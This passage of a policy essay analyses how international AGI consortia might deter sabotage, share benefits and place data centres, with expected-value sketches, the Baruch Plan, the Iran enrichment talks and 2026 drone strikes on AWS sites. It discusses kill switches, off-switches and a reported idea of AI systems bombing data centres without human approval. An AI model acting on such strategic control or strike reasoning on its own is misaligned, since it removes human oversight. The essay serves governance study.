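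Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. States would first set up the authority and its inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had only when the system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls separately.

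Each order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and halted its own work while the Americans still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up the bomb before they could check whether the Soviet Union was building one, which it was. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have refused any sequence, so the dispute over it may have been only one cause of the failure.

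Like the Baruch Plan, MacAskill's draft requires other states to act first. A state has to stay below the compute threshold from the start to keep its good standing, but most of its profits would come after AGI. The two sides could instead exchange small steps. A state might register its chips in return for access to current models, then admit inspectors in return for the first year's revenue. If either side stopped, the other would lose only what it had given in the latest step.

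A state's threat to restart its own project gives the joint project a reason to keep paying, as long as the state could restart before the joint project reaches AGI. Suppose restarting would take 18 months. The threat is credible while AGI is three years away, but once AGI is less than 18 months away, the state could no longer restart in time. Fearon notes the same thing in his model, where the weaker state would keep its bargaining power if it could commit itself to fight later.

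An abstaining state therefore has good reason to keep its researchers, data centres and experience with large models. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow this, whereas MAGIC's limit would make most of it illegal. But a state that can restart its project quickly in the open can also cheat quickly, which would give inspectors less time to catch it.

### What would get an outsider paid

Paying instalments before AGI is the most reliable way to raise an abstaining state's chance of receiving something. The next best guarantee is the state's ability to restart its own project, which protects those instalments until AGI is close. An independent panel and an irrevocable legal right are easy to add and would help while courts and treaties still bind the consortium's members, but they would be weak protection against a project with a decisive advantage.

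After that point, an outsider needs a physical means of blocking the project. A consortium could give abstaining states parts of the divided key. If they held four of the thirteen parts and decryption required ten, the nine founders would always need at least one of them to agree. But once decrypted, the model could run for years without further approval. The regular signal in Bostrom's plan, without which data centres shut down, would suit outsiders better because they could withhold it if payments stopped.

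*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a broader arrangement, in which an international body would control compute and models, but individual states could also monitor development and stop dangerous work. They would do this through collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. This is meant to keep anyone, including the body itself, from gaining tyrannical power. It would protect outsiders more than any share would, but the United States might not agree to give even its closest allies an off-switch, and it would object much more strongly to giving one to China.

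A consortium may pay small profit shares even to states that hold no part of the key and no off-switch. Under MacAskill's formula, Malawi would receive about $400 million a year out of profits of $1 trillion, and a rich consortium would have little to gain by refusing to pay. A rival great power wants guarantees about its security and its place in the world, and a dominant project would have to give up far more to honour them. If China wouldn't believe those guarantees without part of the key or an off-switch, it would be asking for much of the control that founders have.

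## Does a joint project calm or provoke states that threaten sabotage?

The founders of a consortium may refuse to give outsiders an off-switch, but China and Russia already have crude ways to shut the project down, such as hacking its data centres or firing missiles at them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists the energy supply for frontier training as a possible target in its summary of the argument for sabotage deterrence.

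A state that receives part of the project's benefits would lose them by attacking. But the project's members would also control the world's strongest AI, which gives outsiders more to fear.

### What the share has to outweigh

In the main example of the break-even formula, a state with a 10% chance of winning the race wanted a promise of 20% of the benefits, with a 50% chance of being paid. Its expected loss from accidents and sabotage if it raced was 3. If credible threats from rivals against its national project raise that loss to 8, a promise of 10% is enough. Sabotage deterrence can therefore reduce the share of benefits that a consortium has to promise.

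But the state can threaten the joint project in the same way. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and success would spare the state the loss of 50 that it expects from living under someone else's AGI. Retaliation would cost it 10, and it would forfeit its share. Let *h* be the chance that the attack works, *d* the loss it would prevent, *a* the cost of retaliation and *V* what the state expects its share to bring. Sabotage is then better than waiting for the share if

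*hd − a > V*.

With these invented numbers, the share has to be worth more than 15 to the state to prevent an attack. If the state has a 50% chance of receiving what it was promised, the promise must be just over 30%. The table compares the state's choices.

| Choice | Expected value to the state |
|---|---|
| Abstain without a share | −50 |
| Race, expecting to lose 8 through accidents and sabotage | −45 |
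| Race, expecting to lose 3 | −40 |
| Sabotage the joint project | −35 |
| Abstain with a promise of 10%, 20% or 30% | −45, −40 or −35 |

A consortium that pays a state just enough to stop racing may thus leave it willing to attack. A security promise can help as much as money. If the state believed a promise that lowered its expected loss from 50 to 35, it would gain nothing from sabotage, even without a share.

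The sketch assumes that a successful attack restores the old balance of power. Many attacks would only delay the project, so sabotage is less attractive than it appears in the table.

### The United States and China are both members

If both countries govern the project, neither has much reason to attack it while it works as agreed. But either might do so if it suspected the other of taking over the data centres or using what it had learned in a secret project. Each could sabotage the project more easily than any outsider, because its own engineers would work inside it. Russia might also want to stop the project, but would risk retaliation from both powers.

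Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown, contains the most detailed scheme for making the United States and China keep their commitments. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms.

In its critique, Forethought doubts that a state would carry out its threat if a rival broke the deal. Suppose China discovers that the United States has done so. If China destroys the American data centres, it can expect to lose its own, whereas if it does nothing, both countries keep their data centres and race. The fear of retaliation that stops states from attacking in nuclear deterrence could therefore stop a state from punishing a violation here.

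China would also come out of the exchange weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each also keeps chips in storage, safe from the other, and the American advantage in stored chips is ten to one. The threat would have to cover chip factories and robots as well, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Carrying it out would therefore destroy most of both economies.

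A few days' delay in detecting a violation or destroying the computers could be too long if AI were already improving itself. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems might bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would prevent human hesitation from delaying the attack, but people would lose their last chance to notice a false alarm.

If either power attacked a joint project, it would destroy something in which it held a large share. Both would therefore be slower to attack on weak evidence, but that hesitation would also make cheating safer. The members would do better with a switch that pauses the project for a week than with one that wrecks it, because they would be more willing to use the pause.

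A third strong power complicates Plan A further. Forethought expects that if Europe caught up, some European data centres would be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then depend on China to stop a European violation, and China and Europe could break the deal together. If all three ran a single project in shared data centres, each power could keep a switch that worked on every data centre.

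### China abstains for a share

Under MacAskill's plan, a coalition led by the United States would build AGI and pay China to stay out. China has the means to sabotage the project and would have a strong motive, since its rival would control the technology China had given up. The equity that MacAskill's formula gives China, about 1%, would hardly affect that motive.

The coalition's members may see their project as restraint. They want to be far enough ahead to stop at dangerous moments, and they promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. But they would do much larger training runs to get "decisively ahead" of their competitors, and they would eventually build superintelligence.

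Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a regime in which rivals use preventive sabotage against any state's aggressive bid for "unilateral AI dominance". Chinese officials would probably give more weight to the 52% American stake, and to the United States' defence treaties with seven of its eight partners, than to any objection from the coalition that nine governments are not acting unilaterally. MacAskill also writes in Forethought's published plan that it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". He was explaining why Americans might accept the plan, but this also gives China a reason to oppose it.

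More careful wording wouldn't solve the problem, because a coalition that is six months ahead can use that time to stop and test its AI, or to carry on until nobody can challenge it. Either way, outsiders see the coalition collecting chips, guarding its secrets and forbidding others to build a competing model. Even if China trusted the present governments, it might not trust the later ones that would inherit the lead.

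Coalitions with more modest aims than a joint AGI project can also sound threatening. Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges democracies to work together so that they can "collectively dominate the AI value chain", from raw materials to finished services. Its suggestions include faster approval of allied investment and a common industrial policy for critical minerals. A Chinese official who already expects containment would still find support for that view in the paper.

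Good security could make the stand-off more dangerous. MacAskill wants the project's models to be safe from theft even by state hackers. The same defences would probably block mild interference, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then depend on missiles alone.

The coalition could make itself less frightening by giving up something it would need only if it sought dominance. It could train models no larger than companies would have trained anyway, which would reduce its lead, or let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, which would reduce its secrecy. But if China is verifiably abstaining, the coalition needs less of a lead, because its most dangerous competitor is no longer close behind. The very large training runs mainly guard against China cheating or refusing to take part. Better inspections could partly replace them and would provoke China less.

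Barnett and Scher ask what might help states move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement, and mention credible promises of non-aggression and benefit sharing. The promise of non-aggression would have to be the main inducement for China.

### China refuses and loses its trade

If China turns the coalition down and continues its own project, each side has a reason to sabotage the other. The coalition wants to stop the last serious competitor to its monopoly. China fears the coalition's AGI as much as it did before the offer, and has no share in the joint project that it could lose by attacking it.

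MacAskill's draft would exclude China from AI-related trade. The threat of exclusion might persuade China to accept the offer, but once the coalition has excluded China, it can't use that threat to deter an attack.

An effective embargo could even make an attack more likely. Suppose China initially has a 20% chance of winning the race. With the values used above and an expected loss of 3 from accidents and sabotage, racing is worth −25 to China, which is better than the −35 it can expect from sabotaging the coalition. If the embargo cuts its chance of winning to 10%, racing is worth −40, which is worse than sabotage. Sabotage becomes the better choice when the chance falls below about 13%. In 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States cut off its oil, though the embargo was only one of several causes.

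The result depends on how strongly the coalition can retaliate. If retaliation lowered China's payoff by 25 instead of 10, sabotage would be worth −50, no better than doing nothing. China would then keep racing with its smaller chance of success. Since both sides have nuclear weapons, an open attack might well lower China's payoff by much more than 25. Covert sabotage is harder to deter because the coalition might not be able to prove who did it.

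The draft treaty also has no clear way for a country to regain its good standing after losing it. Read literally, the treaty permanently disqualifies a country after a single violation, so that country has no further reason to comply. If it could regain its standing after two years of inspected compliance, it would have a reason to stop its violations. The coalition could hold the country's share of the profits in a separate account until then.

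### Middle powers build without either

A laboratory run by European countries, Canada, Japan and South Korea would initially be too far behind the United States and China to threaten either. The United States could slow it more easily by withholding chips than by attacking its allies. China would probably rather steal the laboratory's model weights than destroy its data centre, because it could use a copy itself.

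The motive for sabotage would grow as the laboratory approached the frontier, partly because each leading power would fear that the other might get the laboratory's models. MacAskill suggests that democracies could build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, and use it as leverage over the United States. They could threaten to race faster with fewer precautions or to sell the weights to China. The threat to sell the weights would give the United States a strong reason to disable the laboratory before it developed a valuable model.

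The middle powers could also threaten either leader's project if they feared that leader would dominate them. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and several middle powers supply equipment that chipmakers can't easily replace.

A share of the profits from the middle powers' laboratory would mean little to the United States or China, which expect to earn more from their own AI. A believable promise not to give either of them exclusive access to the models would do more to protect the laboratory. It is more likely that one of the two would instead offer the middle powers a share of its own profits if they close or merge their laboratory.

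### Giving up the threat before payment

Under MacAskill's draft, a country cannot be in good standing if it has carried out cyberattacks or other aggressive action against members. Members would want this condition because no parliament would vote to pay a government that was hacking its data centres. But China would have to meet the condition from the beginning, while most of the profits would come after AGI, so it would give up its threat of sabotage before it knew whether it would be paid.

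If the project later stopped paying, China would have no benefits left to protect and could threaten the data centres again. But by then the project might have AI good enough to defend them against anything China could do.

The condition is in tension with MacAskill's case for American participation. He mentions that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war if the United States pursued AGI alone, and that such threats might push it towards sharing. A threat could therefore win a country better terms before the treaty exists, while an attack afterwards would forfeit all its benefits. Governments that understood this would have an incentive to make their most alarming threats during the negotiations, when a mistake could prevent any treaty. The draft doesn't specify whether a threat alone counts as aggressive action.

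Under a fairer condition, a state would promise not to attack the project as long as payments arrived and its inspectors had access. A missed payment would release it from that promise. The founders would have to accept a treaty that acknowledged the possibility of an attack, but they face that possibility anyway, and a written rule would at least make an attack easier to predict.

### What a threat can earn

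The sketch also shows that a state better able to damage the project may have to be promised a larger share to cooperate. If the state's potential loss is 50 and it would lose 10 to retaliation, it gains nothing from attacking when its chance of stopping the project is below 20%. Above 20%, each ten-point increase in that chance adds 5 to what the state's share must be worth. If the state has an even chance of being paid, the project must then promise it an additional ten percentage points.

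The members might rationally give a threatening state a share of the project's benefits. If an attack had a 50% chance of destroying those benefits, the members would be better off giving up any share below half than suffering the attack. A state that fully trusted them would accept slightly more than 15%. That leaves plenty of room for an agreement, and a state with better weapons can ask for more.

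Paying states for their ability to stop the project is an unpleasant way to distribute the gains from AGI. Russia has almost no chance of winning the race, so it needs no payment to abstain. MacAskill's formula would give it about 0.12% of the equity, or $1.2 billion a year from profits of $1 trillion. If Russia had a 50% chance of stopping the project, it could demand a promise of 30% under the assumptions above. Four such states could demand 120% in total. Paying any of them would also encourage others, such as North Korea, to improve their weapons and make their own demands.

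A consortium therefore couldn't buy off every possible saboteur. It would have to deter some by threatening retaliation and reassure others that they had little to fear.

Governments also struggle to bargain with a weapon they have to keep secret. A government can show its missiles, but if it reveals how it could break into a data centre, the owner will repair the weakness. The owner may therefore doubt the threat and refuse a reasonable demand. Rendall and colleagues warn that, in a crisis, a government might similarly enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. They add that both sides might go to war believing they had a good chance of winning.

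MacAskill also lists a form of leverage that would not put anyone's data centres at risk. Democracies could buy as many AI chips as possible and offer to use them only in an international project. The United States would then gain computing power if it agreed to share control. Rich US allies might be able to buy chips this way, but countries under chip export controls could not.

### Combining central control with deterrence

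Under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, states could still threaten the joint project after joining it. They would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few guarded sites under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would develop AI there and monitor all contact between its AI systems and the outside world. Members would use its AI for approved purposes and share the resulting technologies. They would also receive computing quotas that better reflected their populations and needs.

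If a member broke the rules, the organisation could restrict its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. The members would have two checks on the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off data centres remotely. In an extreme case, a state with suitable weapons could bomb a site on its own. The sites would be in remote places to limit deaths.

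This arrangement solves an important problem in MacAskill's draft by leaving members some protection after the project built AGI. If the organisation withheld what it owed a member, that member could try to assemble 30% of the votes and switch it off. This power would also make it harder for an American or Chinese majority to use the project to dominate everyone else, reducing the original motive for sabotage.

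The drawback is that 30% of the members could also stop the world's most advanced AI to demand larger quotas. Suppose there are ten members, and each has a 5% chance in any year of wanting to stop the project for a bad reason. If three must agree and their motives are independent, they would have enough votes in about 1% of years. If any member could stop the project alone, at least one would want to in about 40% of years.

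The collective switch thus filters out most bad decisions, while the right to bomb a site unilaterally relies on fear of retaliation to deter them. A state with missiles could attack with or without this strategy, but governments might find an attack easier to justify if a treaty recognised it as a legitimate last resort.

The route to this arrangement is more doubtful. The strategy calls for France, Britain and other European countries to begin with an open coalition. They would announce in advance that they might intervene if anyone developed very advanced AI outside a common framework, but would leave the exact threshold vague. Their measures would start with trade restrictions and could escalate through cyberattacks and other sabotage to missile strikes. The strategy presents this as a warning from endangered states to allies as well as rivals, accompanied by an offer of cooperation.

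A French threat to American data centres would be hard to sustain, since Europe depends on the United States for AI chips and much of its defence. The author argues that France's nuclear weapons would deter a nuclear response, noting that Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to Ukrainian strikes on its territory. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so this is weak evidence of how Washington would treat an ally that attacked it in peacetime. Washington could also respond without nuclear weapons, by cutting off chips or intelligence.

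The author expects a country with AGI to need more than three to five years before it could plausibly gain a decisive military advantage, because it is easier to maintain a nuclear deterrent than to defeat one. That delay would leave time for warnings and milder measures, but it also weakens the case for a missile strike in the first year. If the advantage came within weeks, Europe might not have time to do more than restrict trade.

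The author cites the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent for quick cooperation. It had working institutions about two years after France proposed it in May 1950. The example is fairly encouraging because its six members had fought one another only a few years earlier. However, they were all partners of the United States, which supported the plan. No stronger power could encourage the United States and China to pool their AI in the same way.

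The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. The off-switch seems the more valuable part, and a consortium could adopt it without any European threats. The main obstacle would be the United States, which would have to let other countries switch off the project that had replaced its own.

### Iran: an offer and then an attack

In 2025 the United States offered Iran a place in a shared uranium enrichment project if it gave up enriching uranium by itself. Iran had first proposed a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested the idea during talks in Oman on 11 May, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the United States denied discussing it and that it was unclear whether the two Gulf states would support it.

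Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reports that the United States adopted a version of the consortium that Oman had suggested. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States would monitor it, and Washington wanted the consortium's plants to be outside Iran. The White House envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written proposal on 31 May.

Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) describes a consortium in which Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and perhaps Turkey could join the United States and Iran in supplying fuel to countries that want civilian nuclear power. Iran would temporarily lower its enrichment level to 3% and stop using its underground plants for an agreed period.

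*US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes a proposal under which Iran could continue enriching at low levels while the other countries worked out the details, and the United States would help it get new nuclear power reactors. Iran would have to stop enriching once it began to receive any of the promised benefits.

This order is better for the abstaining state than the one in MacAskill's draft, because Iran would have kept part of its programme until the benefits started. But a small first delivery would have obliged Iran to give up the rest of its leverage. An AGI consortium could improve on this by asking for restrictions in proportion to the benefits it had already delivered.

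The two sides disagreed most about where the plant would be. A senior Iranian official told Axios that Iran might consider a consortium on its own territory, but that one abroad was "certainly doomed to fail". Iran already had a reason to distrust foreign plants, because France had refused to deliver fuel from Eurodif. As a compromise, Omani and Saudi officials proposed an island in the Gulf, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran* (2025), though Iran might have insisted on one of its own islands. Iran International's *Island vibes?* (2025) reports that on 4 June Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said ending enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question".

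Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks was due. American bombers struck Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June, and in early July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency's inspectors. Israel was not a proposed member of the consortium, so even a deal that satisfied both Washington and Tehran might not have restrained it. An AGI consortium would face the same problem with any state outside the agreement that was capable of sabotage.

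After the attacks, Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued that the collapse of the talks had made a regional consortium the most compelling option for everyone. An attack makes it more dangerous for a state to continue its own project, but it can also destroy the trust that an agreement needs, especially if it comes during negotiations. In the break-even example, raising the expected loss to 8 halved the necessary share. If the attack also halves the state's confidence that it will be paid, from 50% to 25%, the necessary share returns to 20%.

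The US bombing of Iran's nuclear sites is more relevant to weaker states with AI projects than to China. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could do little to stop the bombers, so the United States took a much smaller risk than it would by bombing Chinese data centres. Bombs also destroy centrifuges more reliably than they destroy an AI model, because copies of the model may survive elsewhere.

The dispute over location applies more directly to China. Iran refused to give up enrichment plants on its own soil for a share in one abroad, even under threat of attack. MacAskill's draft would put all the project's computing power in the founding countries, so if China joined as an abstaining state, it would also have to give up its own projects for a share in one abroad.

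## One large target or fewer targets?

Iran cared where a shared enrichment plant would be built because the country that hosts a plant can close or seize it. The location of an AGI project's data centres matters for the same reason, and because it affects how easily attackers can reach them. An attacker may want to halt the work, steal the model weights, or gain control from inside, for example by giving the AI a hidden loyalty. Merging national projects can make one of these attacks harder and another easier.

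The simplest case is an attacker who wants to halt all the work. Suppose three separate projects each run at one site, and the attacker has an independent 30% chance of disabling each site. The chance of stopping all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the projects merge at one site that is no better protected, the chance rises to 30%. The merged project could spend more on guards and air defence, but it would have to cut the attacker's chance back to 2.7% to be as hard to stop as the three together. It could also run several sites, and the proposals differ considerably on where to put them.

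### Singapore, the founding countries, or everywhere

MAGIC would put everything in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Neither great power could then seize the machines with its own police. But both could still hit them with missiles, and about six million people live on Singapore's roughly 740 square kilometres. MAIM's proponents want large data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would endanger fewer people.

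The plan to cut the facility's machines off from the internet also conflicts with two other ideas for MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues think researchers wouldn't have to move to the site, because they can do much of the work remotely. In some versions, MAGIC would also lend computing power to outsiders through a "compute bank". MAGIC would have to bring the researchers to Singapore or open a connection that hackers could attack. The alternative design, with fewer than ten linked laboratories, would need even more connections.

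MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought's treaty text allows the whole second half to be in one country, so the project might have only two sites. The partners would also need time to build their half. A hundred-day training run at the treaty's compute threshold needs about 290,000 chips, and half of that is almost twice what the G7 countries other than the United States had in October 2025. Until the partners built more data centres, most of the project would be in the United States.

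*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive), the basis of the Baruch Plan, proposed spreading dangerous atomic plants around the world. The international authority's charter would fix the location of plants and stockpiles so that no country had an advantage. According to the report, guards could not be expected to hold a plant against the country around it, and a United Nations force there could be "little more than a token". Protection would come mainly from other countries having plants of their own and time to respond, because a government that seized the plants on its territory would need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect a war. Keeping stockpiles small and in forms unsuitable for bombs would help preserve that delay.

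The authors also wrote that while all the plants were in the United States, other countries had to either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. Those countries could feel safer only once the authority ran similar plants inside their own borders. China could make the same complaint about MacAskill's layout.

| Layout | Largest share that one government could seize | What the others would still have |
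|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, one site | 100%, in the host country | Nothing |
| MAGIC, nine equal laboratories in nine countries | 11% | 89% |
| MacAskill's draft | 50%, in the United States | 50%, possibly all in one country |
| Acheson-Lilienthal | Left to the charter | Comparable plants of their own |

The 1946 scheme works less well for AI. A government that seized a data centre with a trained model in it could use the model the same day, so the others would not get a year's warning. Spreading out the sites balances computing power between countries, but a country that took over one of nine equal laboratories, with only 11% of the chips, could still have the entire model if every site held the weights.

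A monopoly also wouldn't make illegal work as easy to notice as it would have been with uranium. The chapter on the authority's functions, also on Atomic Archive, argues that it is far easier to find an operation that shouldn't exist than to prove that someone is misusing a lawful one. That was a good argument when uranium had few commercial uses. Today thousands of data centres are used for legitimate work, so another one is not suspicious in itself.

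Moving to a balanced layout takes years in either case. The report's section on the transition, available on Atomic Archive, says that American plants would stay where they were in the meantime, which would leave the United States in a favourable position if the plan collapsed. The report offered this as reassurance to Americans. An AGI project might finish its work before its transition ended, and the balance would then come too late.

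### When spare sites help

Suppose a project has four sites, and an attacker disables each independently with probability 0.3. The chance that the project halts depends on how many sites it needs.

| Sites needed to continue | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 0.8% |
| Any two | 8% |
| Any three | 35% |
| All four | 76% |

Each site has a 30% chance of being halted, so a project that needs three of its four sites is slightly easier to stop than one with a single site. Having four sites makes the project much safer only if it can continue with one or two of them.

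That is expensive, because each site would need 290,000 chips to do the hundred-day run alone. Four sites would need 1.16 million, slightly more than the United States had in total in October 2025. A cheaper project could divide 290,000 chips among the sites, but if only one survived, the run would take 400 days instead of 100, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted to delay the project.

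Four sites may also depend on one another, even if they are far apart. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, which is much easier within a site than across an ocean, so managers would be tempted to train the model in one country, run experiments in another and serve customers from a third. Losing the training site would then still stop the training, despite the project being spread across several countries.

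The two halves in MacAskill's draft have the same problem. The chance of a halt is 9% if either half can continue alone and 51% if the project needs both. The draft requires the equal split but leaves open whether each half must be able to work by itself, which matters more to an attacker than any other fact about the layout.

### Sites that fail together

The low figures assume that the sites fail independently. That assumption is wrong if every site runs the same software, gives the same administrators access or installs updates from the same supplier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker finds a fault that disables all four sites, while each site's total risk stays at 30%. The chance of losing all four is then about 10%, more than twelve times the 0.8% in the table, and adding a fifth identical site would hardly lower it.

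A backup site gives little protection if the same intruder can get into both it and the main site. During the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, a cyberattack destroyed data at two Iranian banks, Sepah and Pasargad, and stopped their services nationwide on 17 June. Engineers at Dotin, a company that supplies software to Iranian banks, tried the backup site and found that its data had been destroyed too, according to a senior engineer quoted in Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). Online banking and cash machines were largely out of use for weeks. This is one engineer's account, but the kind of failure it describes is familiar.

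An AGI project's sites would probably share many tools and suppliers. MacAskill's draft lets the organisation hire a single company to develop the AI, and that company would want the same tools everywhere. The sites would also depend on the same few chipmakers for replacement chips, so an attack on a chip factory could slow all of them. Using two contractors with different software, and keeping some backups offline under separate administrators, would reduce the shared risk but cost more and slow joint work.

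### Strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

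AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that the region can survive the loss of one. The drones knocked out two of the three in the Emirates. Water from fire-suppression systems caused some of the damage. Several large banks, two payment companies and the delivery service Careem reported disruptions.

At first the damage seemed manageable. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported progress with repairs in the Emirates within two days. It also noted that the strikes had caused local disruption, while earlier AWS software faults had caused outages around the world. But another drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, according to a Financial Times report cited by NDTV. The whole Bahrain region went offline that month when it lost a second zone.

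On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data and resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. AWS said the damage affected several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*).

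Data centres in Iran were also damaged. A strike on 11 March hit Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran while the bank was processing military salaries, according to The Jerusalem Post, but Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), citing an Iranian news agency, calls the target an administrative building. On 6 April an Israeli-US strike damaged the data centre at Sharif University of Technology, which supports Iran's AI platform, according to state media quoted in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

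Other reports are less certain. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with missiles on 21 July, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku*.

None of these places was training a frontier model, and none was in a country with nuclear weapons, so the strikes tell us little about the chance that China would bomb a data centre in Virginia. They are better evidence of how vulnerable the buildings are. Drones were enough to put them out of action, and because the war continued for months, damage that was at first temporary became permanent. Amazon's zones are within 100 kilometres of one another. Having several zones protects customers from a fire or a power cut, but an air force can treat the whole group as one target. Copies stored in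 other regions survived, so an AGI project would do well to keep its backups on another continent.

The strikes also weaken the case for a neutral host. The Emirates and Bahrain became targets because they had American bases, and the Revolutionary Guards justified the Bahrain strike by claiming that AWS handled American military work there. Singapore already lets American warships use its naval base. An enemy that thought a laboratory there was doing military research for the United States might not regard it as neutral.

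The Emirates are already reconsidering a single large site, a 5-gigawatt AI campus planned for 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centres across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials are also considering air defences and putting some of the buildings underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

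At that size, spreading the computing across sites need not lose much. Ten sites would have 500 megawatts each, and the hundred-day run at MacAskill's threshold would draw about 400, so any one of them could do the run alone if it had enough chips. But all ten would still be within range of the same drones.

### Attacking several countries at once

A consortium's membership may protect its sites better than physical fortification does. An attacker who has to hit data centres in four countries risks retaliation from all four. In the earlier sketch of sabotage, raising the attacker's loss from retaliation from 10 to 25 made an attack pointless, and extra members could have that effect.

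But the partners would have to retaliate, and a government whose own territory was untouched might prefer to stay out. Spreading the sites across members makes staying out less likely, because an attacker would have to hit more members to stop the project. That holds only if the surviving sites can continue. If the project needs all its sites, an attacker can stop it by hitting the one with the weakest air defences or the most hesitant government, and the other members' strength won't help much.

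Iran attacked data centres in two countries on the same morning, so having to attack more than one country didn't deter it. But it was already under attack and had much less to lose than a country at peace. Membership probably works best as a deterrent against open attacks in peacetime and worst against hackers.

The danger will also change as the work advances. Hastings-Woodhouse advises an American project to plan for sabotage and threats of military action as it approaches its final stages. By then it would be too late to start building a second data centre, so the spare sites would have to be ready well before anyone had a strong reason to attack.

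### Nine hands on the switch

MacAskill's kill switches, which are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, also give attackers another way to halt it. If any one of the nine founding leaders could stop everything, and each switch independently had a 5% chance of misuse during the project, the chance of at least one misuse would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, which is higher than the 30% risk for a single undefended site. Misuse includes a leader panicking or being blackmailed, a false alarm, and a hacker breaking into whichever of the nine governments has the weakest security.

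Forethought's draft describes "kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to", which could mean that each leader can shut the project down alone or that several must agree. It could also mean that each leader controls only the data centres in their own country. In that case, a rogue leader could stop only their own country's part of the project, but nobody outside the United States could stop the American half.

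Requiring three leaders to act together would reduce the chance of misuse to under 1%, if their mistakes are independent. The switches would still be fairly useful. If the United States seized the project and each of the other eight governments had only an even chance of daring to respond, at least three would do so 86% of the time. But the eight are mostly close American allies and might all hesitate for the same reasons. The eight would also share a weakness if one company made all the switches.

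Misusing the switches does less harm if they only pause the machines. A switch that destroys chips would be a far more attractive target for a hacker.

### Copies, thieves and governments that leak

Merging projects gives thieves fewer targets. If three separate projects each had an independent 20% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A single project would lower that risk unless its own chance of theft was above 49%. But if the merged project were a year ahead of everyone outside it, a thief who stole its weights would gain that year of progress at once.

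Backups make this harder. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of destroying each copy of the weights, a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each copy, and all these events are independent.

| Complete copies, each at a different site | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 19% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 37% |

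The second copy is clearly worthwhile. If theft and loss are equally bad, the third is too, but the fourth isn't, because it adds more than four percentage points to the risk of theft and removes less than two from the risk of loss. In practice theft may be worse, because a project can retrain a lost model but nobody can take back stolen weights. If theft is twice as bad as loss, two copies are enough. If nine laboratories each held the full model, it would be almost impossible to destroy every copy but quite easy to steal one.

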